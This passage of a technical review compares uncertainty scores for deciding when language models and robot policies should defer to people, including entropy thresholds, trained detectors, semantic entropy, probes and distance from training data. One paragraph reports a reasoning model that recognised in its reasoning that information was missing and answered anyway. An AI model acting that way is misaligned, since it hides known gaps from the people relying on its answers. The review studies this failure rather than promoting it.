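They compared two ways of detecting the steps where the model needed help. One was a conformal threshold on entropy, set to miss at most 20% of those steps. The other was a small neural network trained on the expert's labels. For every token in a step, the network took as input the entropy, the negative log-probability, and estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty computed from the logits.

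They also tested both methods on 469 attempts with objects that were in new positions or that the robot had not seen before. The table's last column is approximate because it is calculated from the study's averages.

| Setting | Method | Accuracy | Flagged, of steps needing help | Flagged, of other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Trained detector | 0.89 | 78% | 7% |
| Familiar | Entropy threshold | 0.48 | 82% | 64% |
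| Changed | Trained detector | 0.69 | 43% | 12% |
| Changed | Entropy threshold | 0.50 | 75% | 69% |

Accuracy is a poor test of whether entropy is informative here. Only about 27% of the familiar steps needed help, so a detector that never asked for help would have an accuracy of 0.73. The entropy threshold's accuracy was 0.48 because it was set to favour catching problems over avoiding false alarms. It flagged 82% of the steps that needed help and 64% of those that didn't, whereas a random score would have flagged equal shares of both.

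The trained detector caught almost as many of the familiar steps that needed help as the single entropy threshold did, with about a ninth of the false alarms. It used only the model's token distributions and logits, so these contained far more information than the threshold could use. But the detector needed an expert to label every step. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded caught 19% of the familiar steps that needed help.

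Both methods got worse when the objects changed. For entropy, the gap between the two flagged shares shrank from 18 percentage points to 6, close to what random flagging would give. The trained detector missed more than half of the steps that needed help. Karli and colleagues point out that the conformal guarantee no longer applies in this setting.

When the researchers judged whole attempts instead of steps, the entropy threshold flagged every attempt at least once, even on familiar tasks. An attempt lasted about 15 steps, so a threshold that flags 64% of harmless steps will almost certainly flag at least one. A threshold can therefore flag every attempt either because the score is flat or because it is checked many times.

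Some of what the detector learned from real robots transferred to simulation. A version trained on all the real-robot data correctly classified 82% of simulated attempts by a different copy of the model, compared with 94% for a detector trained on the simulation.

*SAFE* (2025) found weaker signals in the same kind of model. It tested the average and maximum of the token entropies and negative log-probabilities on ten simulated household tasks. These scores separated failed attempts from successful ones with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69 for π0-FAST and 0.44 to 0.54, which is about chance, for another model, OpenVLA. A detector trained on the models' internal states averaged 0.77 to 0.78 on tasks left out of its training.

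Averaged over the two models, the token scores had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.56 on "seen" tasks and 0.54 to 0.62 on "unseen" ones. The "unseen" tasks were those left out when training the detector, but both robot models had already been fine-tuned on the benchmark that the tasks came from. Token scores need no detector training, so for them the two groups are just different selections of tasks. The higher AUROCs on "unseen" tasks therefore do not mean that token scores became more informative on unfamiliar tasks.

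### Changing the number of demonstrations

*INSIGHT* varied the robot's setting and *SAFE* varied the tasks used to train a detector. Neither varied the number of demonstrations the robot model had learned from, so neither shows directly what happens to a token-level score as demonstrations become sparse.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, added demonstrations in rounds, choosing situations in which their robot model was most uncertain. Their score measures how far a situation is from those in the demonstrations, using the model's internal representation. It isn't a token-level score, since the model doesn't write its movements as tokens. The score did about as well as disagreement between two separately trained models, both at choosing new demonstrations and at choosing which situations to pass to a stronger model.

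They also found that a score does well on these tests mainly by identifying which tasks have too few demonstrations. The tests show little about whether the score can rank situations within one task, because the same starting position can lead to success or failure by chance. The earlier example of common and rare facts had the same problem.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) tested token entropy with only 20 stored demonstrations per task. At each step, π0-FAST retrieved the demonstrations most similar to the current scene and used them as context, much as a language model uses worked examples in a prompt. When the robot asked for help, a separately trained expert model chose the action.

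| Rule for asking | Steps with a request | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 62.8% |
| Ask at random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Ask when entropy is high | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Ask when a trained estimate of the action's error is high | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Asking by entropy led to more successes than asking at random, but it also used more help, so the 4.7-point difference may not all come from better choices about when to ask. The actions the robot took without help are better evidence. With random requests, the average error of these actions should be about the same however often the robot asks. The error was lower with the entropy rule in all four groups of tasks, which suggests that entropy was informative. However, the formula in the paper calculates this error from the trained estimate rather than the expert's actual actions.

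A threshold on single steps doesn't guarantee any particular success rate for whole tasks. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues therefore ran the robot with each candidate threshold on a set of calibration tasks and counted the failures $F$. If the true failure rate were exactly the highest acceptable rate $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing so few failures in $N$ attempts would be:

$$p = \Pr\bigl[\text{Binomial}(N, \epsilon) \le F\bigr]$$

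They accepted a threshold only if this probability was very small. Among the accepted thresholds, they chose the one that led to the fewest requests for help.

This test also needs data that may not be available for rare tasks. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 20%, and an engineer tests one threshold at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 attempts, the threshold passes if there are at most 30 failures. With 20 attempts, it passes only if there are none, and with fewer than 14 it can't pass. Testing several thresholds at once requires a stricter significance level, and so more attempts.

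The researchers then added the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations in several rounds. Success rates rose and requests for help became less frequent, but the best threshold changed differently in each group of tasks. So a threshold that was right for a small set of demonstrations wasn't reliable for a larger one, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. The researchers tracked only the trained estimate in these rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy became more or less informative as demonstrations were added.

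### When the warning goes to a person

A model can also use a score to decide when to ask a question or express doubt, instead of handing over the whole case. In the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 to give a probability for each piece the person might mean, then computed the entropy of these probabilities. The entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66 for detecting wrong moves. A threshold at the median entropy flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves and 41% to 48% of the correct ones. A random score would have flagged half of each.

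These elicited beliefs did not clearly improve ranking over token probabilities. For GPT-4.1, the stated probability of the chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.644 for the token probability. The stated probability did have a much lower ECE, at 0.15 compared with 0.44.

The entropy of the models' stated beliefs rose clearly as the person's instructions became vaguer. It barely rose when the researchers added similar pieces to the board, although the error rate went from 19% to 50%. The models often moved their highest probability to one similar piece instead of spreading probability across all of them, so they were nearly as confident in the wrong piece as they had been in the right one.

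Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded moves to 210 people, who could see the AI's message but usually not the board. The participants decided whether to accept each move.

| AI's message | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus doubt on moves known to be wrong | 36% | 74% |
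| Description, plus doubt when belief entropy was high | 50% | 60% |

Accurately placed doubt helped people reject errors. Compared with the description alone, doubt based on the model's own entropy lowered acceptance of correct moves by 18 percentage points and of wrong moves by only 7. The change in people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones was not statistically significant, so the evidence of harm is only suggestive, although one would expect this result from a nearly random signal. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this part of the study.

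Some systems let the model decide when to defer, but a model can recognize that it lacks information and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models questions with an essential fact missing. After reinforcement learning on such questions, a Qwen3 model noted in its reasoning that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, but declined to answer in only 63.6%. It therefore identified the problem and answered anyway in at least 14% of cases. Using a separate program to compare a score with a threshold avoids this failure, because the program decides whether the case goes to a person.

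### Who benefits from deferral

A deferral system can raise average accuracy while helping some groups much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. The models had all learned shortcuts that work for most cases. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and those patients may still need a diagnosis.

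On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers raised the threshold until the model answered only half of all cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the model deferred more.

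Deferral raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the group's wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases in a group right, and the threshold defers 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. That leaves 30 right and 30 wrong, so accuracy on the remaining cases is 50%, down from 60%. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups had unusually many confident errors, which a confidence threshold does not defer.

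They analysed this using the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Deferral removes the cases with margins closest to zero. The table shows what happens to three groups if their margins are normally distributed with the same spread and the threshold for all three is one standard deviation from zero.

| Accuracy without deferral | Share the model still answers | Accuracy on those answers |
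|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the last group, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones, so a stricter threshold lowers accuracy. The model also defers more cases in both weaker groups than in the strongest one. The very low coverage in African languages suggests that people in those groups may have to wait for a human far more often, even if the score works well enough to keep errors down.

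These datasets group examples by whether they fit a misleading shortcut, not by how much training data is available. But examples that contradict a shortcut are less common than those that fit it, and a model can make the same confident errors on a rare fact or an unusual company rule. These errors would not be visible in a system's average accuracy after deferral, so an evaluation should report accuracy and coverage for each group separately.

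Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any deferral. Deferral then improved accuracy in every group. This training method requires knowing each training example's group, which developers often don't.

### A weak score as one input among several

A score that is too weak to use alone for deferral may still be worth combining with others, since it takes almost no compute. If four scores each have an AUROC of 0.60, follow normal distributions, and are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, adding them gives an AUROC of 0.69. Real scores are correlated, so the gain would usually be smaller.

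If a system defers to a person whenever any signal crosses its threshold, an uncertainty score that is high on every case makes it defer every case. If it defers only when all the signals cross their thresholds, a saturated score, which never crosses, blocks every deferral. Each kind of score is harmless under the other rule. A weighted sum avoids both problems, because a score that is the same on every case adds the same amount to each total and leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

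*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* combined its 19 scores using 100 labelled answers. It converted each score to an estimated probability that the answer was right, then fitted a linear model. This raised Llama 3 8B's prediction-rejection ratio from 0.78 for the best single score to 0.82 on trivia questions, and from 0.72 to 0.75 on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose by the same amount on mathematics but did not improve on trivia. Averaging the raw scores, which have different scales, did worse than the best single score in all four tests. A decision tree did much worse than averaging, perhaps because 100 examples were too few.

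The study does not report how much the token-level scores contributed to these gains. Even 100 labelled answers may be hard to collect for rare cases, and weights fitted to common cases can fail on rare ones in the same way a threshold can.

Another approach starts with entropy and corrects it through training. In *AdaNav*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this to robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, such as which door to take. Their system decides when the model should stop to reason before its next move, rather than when it should ask a person. They found that a brief rise in entropy was a poor warning because it also occurred on many successful routes, but entropy that stayed high usually meant the robot was failing.

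The system therefore combines the history of the entropy with the current camera view and the instruction. Early in training, a simple rule based on average entropy decides when to reason. Reinforcement learning then gradually replaces that rule with a learned one:

$$p_{\text{final}} = \lambda_t\, p_{\text{entropy rule}} + (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{learned}}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training, not a deferral threshold. With only 6,000 training episodes, the method improved the success rate by an average of 20% on one standard navigation test. The method only needs entropy to be informative enough to guide the first stage of training, and the final rule can give it less weight if other inputs are more useful.

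## Other signals and repairs when data are sparse

If a token-level score ranks rare cases badly, an engineer can rescale it, compute a different score from the same model, or train a new score. Rescaling takes the least effort but barely changes the ranking. The other scores can improve the ranking, but most of them either use the same probabilities or need graded examples of the rare case, which the engineer may not have.

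### Rescaling the score

Platt scaling turns a raw score $s$ into a confidence with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The engineer chooses $a$ and $b$ so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of graded answers. Temperature scaling instead divides the logits by a single number, chosen the same way.

If $a$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC and the available combinations of coverage and error rate don't change. For example, if five answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and the engineer halves them all, a threshold of 0.25 accepts the same three answers that a threshold of 0.5 accepted before.

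Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found much the same in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* when they adjusted the targets used to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in an answer. In one version, the target was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with each other. In another, it was the actual accuracy of answers with that level of agreement. The second target gave an ECE 0.27 lower than the first but did not measurably change the AUROC (−0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.01).

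When there are more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence, because it acts on the logits and not on the final confidence. For example, a question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a higher top probability than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, which reverses the order. A single temperature for all questions adds no information about any of them, but these changes in order can move the AUROC a little in either direction.

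An engineer could also fit a separate adjustment for rare cases. This can rank them higher or lower relative to common cases, but it doesn't change the order among the rare cases.

### Disagreement between models

Comparing several models, as described earlier, can separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Given $M$ models with next-token distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and an average distribution $\bar p$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

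$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The disagreement is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average of their individual entropies. The table applies this formula to the earlier example of two models choosing between Sweden (the right answer) and Norway.

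| Probability of Sweden, model 1 | Probability of Sweden, model 2 | Total | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the last row, both models are nearly certain of the same wrong country, so the formula gives no model uncertainty. Sparse data can produce this kind of agreement. Fellaji and Pennerath's image classifiers disagreed less as their training sets shrank below about a thousand photographs.

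Training several large models takes a lot of computation, so some researchers create variants of one model by adding random noise to its weights. *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TokUR, which adds noise to two of the weight matrices in every attention layer (the layers that relate each token to earlier ones). The noise has a simple "low-rank" structure, so it takes little memory. The unmodified model writes the answer, and five noisy versions each compute a next-token distribution at every step. The method then applies the formula to each token and averages the results over the answer.

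The table compares the AUROC of ordinary entropy and TokUR's model uncertainty for two Llama models on three sets of mathematics problems, listed from easiest to hardest.

| Problems | Entropy, 1B | Model uncertainty, 1B | Entropy, 8B | Model uncertainty, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.745 |
| MATH500 | 0.571 | 0.616 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.561 | 0.621 | 0.559 | 0.574 |

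Model uncertainty beat entropy in every comparison, by 0.01 to 0.06, but it was still a weak signal on the harder problems. The method's data uncertainty did about as well as ordinary entropy, so the gain came from separating out the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, and there is reason to doubt that their method, TokUR, would respond to it. In theory, a wider range of weights should fit the data when data are sparse than when they are plentiful. TokUR adds noise of the same strength to the weights in both cases, so it can detect sparse data only if a model's outputs are more sensitive to small weight changes on tasks for which it had few training examples.

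Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the same idea to π0.5, a robot model that produces movements as continuous numbers and so has no token probabilities for them. Their score was the variance among the movements planned by the original model and four noisy versions of it. Across 12 sets of simulated tasks with altered scenes or objects, this score separated failed attempts from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.866. Variance among movements sampled from the unmodified model reached 0.814. The entropy of the predicted arm positions, computed from the same kind of samples, averaged 0.843 and beat the noisy-version score on six of the 12 sets.

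The method needs no training, but choosing the noise strength requires graded attempts. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot arm, where raising it to 0.3 lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40. Lee and Har chose the real-arm value using 20 successes and 10 failures. With that sample, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.09 at an AUROC of 0.75.

The experiment with the real arm comes closest to a test with sparse data, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on only 50 demonstrations, all with a green cup. In 50 attempts with a black cup, the score had an AUROC of 0.862. Nobody repeated the test with more or fewer demonstrations.

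### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy corrects for the fact that a model can word one answer in many ways. The engineer samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, often with the help of another language model. The score is the entropy of the shares $q_c$ of the groups:

$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

If six of ten answers name Lyon, three name Paris and one names Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.90, regardless of how the model phrased them. The method needs neither labels nor access to probabilities, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them adds more.

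Semantic entropy helps when the score varies with wording rather than with correctness. It helps much less when the score is flat or saturated, because its samples are drawn from the same token probabilities. A one-letter answer has no wording to vary, so with enough samples its semantic entropy approaches the entropy over the letters.

Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors. If a model names Chicago as the birthplace of an obscure basketball player in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, whether or not Chicago is right. This is a serious weakness for rare facts, since models often default to the same few famous names. Mudgal's study of small models found the same problem in Gemma 3. In Grimbly's tests on African languages, taking up to 40 samples barely helped.

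The experiment with GPT-4.1-mini also suggests that consistent errors are common. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the share of its answers that agreed, its ECE ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. They attribute this to overconfidence in the shares, meaning the answers agreed more often than they were right. Ten samples also allow only 11 possible shares, so ties are common when most of a model's answers are unanimous.

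### Training a model to report its confidence

Instead of computing a score from existing outputs, a developer can train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned models to end each answer with a confidence. The loss considers every confidence level $i$ from 0 to $N$ and weights its squared error by the probability $q_i$ that the model gives it:

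$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Like log loss, this loss is lowest on average when the confidence matches the true rate of right answers, so training needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer.

Li and colleagues tested how many graded answers this takes by training on 500 to 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts from Wikipedia. Average AUROC and ECE over five question sets were good with about 2,000 or more training questions. That is a modest number for a common kind of question, but the experiment did not vary how rare the questions' subjects were.

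The kind of question also mattered. The table shows the AUROC of a Llama model's stated confidence before training, after training on HotpotQA, and after training on school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Test questions | Untrained | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.655 |
| Trivia | 0.602 | 0.682 | 0.598 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.543 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
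| Yes-or-no reasoning | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| School mathematics | 0.503 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Training on HotpotQA helped on mathematics as much as training on mathematics did, but the model trained on mathematics was no better than the untrained one on trivia and slightly worse on HotpotQA. A developer therefore can't assume that confidence learned from one kind of question will transfer to a rarer one. The baseline was the untrained model's stated confidence, so these results don't show an improvement over token probabilities.

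Steyvers and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped less in domains outside the training data. It raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the three training domains, but by only 0.05 on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions. On the misconceptions, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 although AUROC improved. Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain the gains.

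Their unconverted targets came entirely from the model's own sampled answers, and AUROC was just as high as with targets adjusted for accuracy. This suggests that a developer with many ungraded questions about a rare subject could train on them without knowing any of the right answers. The trained model needs only one answer per question, but it would learn to be confident in errors it makes consistently.

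### What trained confidence measures on unfamiliar questions

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training. The average correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

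Part of that jump may come from a change in how the researchers obtained the prediction. They had the untrained models write a number, but for the trained models they used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The entropy of the untrained models' option probabilities would have been a stricter baseline.

The trained predictions in fact followed that entropy closely on unfamiliar topics. Yax and colleagues define a model's consistency on a question with $M$ options as:

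$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all its probability on one option. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right answer, still has a consistency of 0.88.

After one of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, was trained on medical questions, its predictions on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with the probability of the right answer (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with the probability of the right answer. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed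 consistency again.

The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training questions. The further away a question was, the more the prediction tended to match consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). A trained confidence may therefore add little to the entropy of the model's own probabilities on a rare subject. The training sets were also large, with about 10,000 science questions, repeated eight times, or about 100,000 in medicine and arithmetic.

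### Reading intermediate layers

A language model passes its input through many layers, and only the last produces token probabilities. Earlier layers might contain information about the model's knowledge that those probabilities lack. In the robot study *SAFE*, for instance, a detector trained on internal states was much better at detecting failures than token scores were.

Yax and colleagues tested this by moving their probe from the end of the network to the middle. The probe still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy on familiar questions. The middle layers therefore reflected how concentrated the answer would be before the model had computed any token probabilities, but showed no sign of extra information about which concentrated answers were wrong.

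Where in the text the probe takes its reading can also matter. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained probes on easy science and common-sense questions and tested them on difficult ones. Averaged over three models and two test sets, the AUROC was 0.53 for probes that read the final layer just after the question and 0.65 for probes that read it after the answer. Stating confidence after the answer also worked better in ConfTuner, with an average AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.643 for stating it first. A signal that comes before the answer takes less computation, because the system can defer without writing anything, but it appears to be less informative.

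### A detector needs examples of errors

A probe learns to recognise errors by comparing them with correct answers, so its training data must contain both. Suppose one in a thousand requests concerns a rare subject and the model gets 40% of those wrong. Collecting 100 errors would take about 250,000 requests, and someone would have to find and grade the 250 rare ones among them. The developer could also use these examples to train the model itself. A detector trained on more common cases may miss the rare errors, as the detector in *INSIGHT* did when the objects changed.

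Hager and colleagues tried to train a detector without any hard questions. They damaged a copy of the model so that it became uncertain about easy questions, trained a probe on the copy, and used the probe on the original model. They damaged the copy with either dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers, or unlearning, which trains the copy to do worse on about 11,700 easy science questions. They chose the amount of damage that made the probe's confidence vary most on easy questions.

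The table averages their results over 12 settings, combining three models, two sets of hard questions, and readings before and after the answer.

| Model used to train the probe | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Copy with dropout | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Copy with unlearning | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Both methods greatly improved calibration, but neither improved ranking on average. AUROC rose in six of the 12 settings with dropout and in four with unlearning. Training with the damaged copies seems to have made the probes less confident overall, much as recalibration would have, but without needing graded hard questions.

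The researchers also trained probes on ambiguous or unanswerable questions. This did not help, which suggests that uncertainty about an unclear question is a poor substitute for uncertainty about something the model has not learned.

### Distance from the training data

A system can also check whether an input resembles anything in the training data, which requires no graded answers at all. The score that Keller and colleagues built for robots converts each input into a list of numbers taken from the model's internal representation. It then compares that list with the lists for the training examples:

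$$u = 1 - \mathbf{s}^{\top}(S + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{s}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ lists how similar the input is to each training example. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows, and a length $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. The matrix $S$ contains the similarities between training examples, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

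With a single training example and a $\lambda$ of 0.001, the score is 0.001 for an identical input, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. Adding a nearby training example never raises the score. Unlike entropy, the score therefore responds to sparse data by design, at least to the extent that the model's internal representation separates different inputs.

It is also fast. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for disagreement between two separately trained models. It mainly requires access to the training examples. These are easy to get for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand, but not for the pretraining text of a large language model, which is enormous and usually unpublished.

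Keller and colleagues used ten tasks, seven of which had no demonstrations at first. Their distance score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with how often the robot failed at each task, averaged over the start of the experiment and a later round with more demonstrations. The correlation was 0.75 for disagreement between two models, 0.82 for the number of demonstrations for each task, and −0.09 for token entropy from the robot's language component. That component doesn't generate the robot's movements, so the last result doesn't directly test a token-level score for them.

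Within a task, the distance score was much weaker, partly because chance affects the outcome of each attempt. Two versions of the score had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61 for identifying which starting positions would lead to failure, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for two measures of disagreement between models.

A model can still succeed on an unfamiliar input. One version of the score separated instructions containing a single typo from the originals with an AUROC of 0.97. Some changes that the score detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others led to complete failure. Certain changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well reduced the success rate by about 40 points. When the researchers varied the inputs within each task, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction, the AUROC for predicting failure rose to 0.79.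 The score is therefore more useful when unfamiliar inputs differ widely in how much they affect the model.

The layer a score is computed from also affects what it can detect. When an instruction named objects missing from the scene, scores computed separately from the images and the instruction did no better than chance, because each input was familiar on its own. Scores from later layers, which combine the two, detected the mismatch. But one of these scores missed a 3-centimetre error in the reported position of the robot's hand, which a score computed from the position readings alone detected every time.

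Lee and Har found that the usefulness of distance scores varied greatly between settings. In simulation, two distance scores averaged AUROCs of 0.625 and 0.736, compared with 0.866 for their own method. On the real arm, which performed a single task with a new cup, one of these distance scores had the highest AUROC, at 0.948.

For language models, a question about an obscure player's birthplace has almost the same form as one about a famous player, so its distance from the training data could be small even though the model never learned the answer. And if every question in a rare language is far from the training data, the score will be close to 1 for all of them.

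### Comparison of the signals

The costs in the table are in addition to writing one ordinary answer.

| Signal | Access needed | Labelled examples needed | Cost | Evidence under sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Confidence values | A set of graded answers | Almost none | Can correct the level, but not the order among rare cases |
| Several trained models | Training data and the ability to train | None beyond the training data | One more training run and one more pass per model | Uninformative in image classifiers below about 1,000 photographs; about as good as distance for robots |
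| Noisy copies of one model | Model weights | None in principle, but 30 graded attempts to set the noise on a real robot | About four or five extra passes | AUROC of 0.86 on a robot with 50 demonstrations; no test varied the amount of data |
| Semantic entropy | Text output only | None | About ten sampled answers, plus grouping | Misses consistent errors; the related self-consistency score barely helped in African languages |
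| Probe on an intermediate layer | Internal activations | About 10,000 to 100,000 in the main study | Training once, then very little | Follows the model's consistency, not its accuracy |
| Trained confidence | Ability to fine-tune | About 2,000 for a common kind of question; none if the targets are the model's own agreement | Training once, then a few tokens or a second pass | Gains shrink on unfamiliar kinds of question |
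| Probe trained on a damaged copy | Model weights and activations | About 1,000 easy questions | Damaging a copy and training a probe, then very little | Better calibration on hard questions, but no better ranking on average |
| Distance from training data | Internal activations and training examples | None | One pass over the training examples, then very little | Identifies tasks with few demonstrations; only slightly better than chance within a task unless inputs vary widely |
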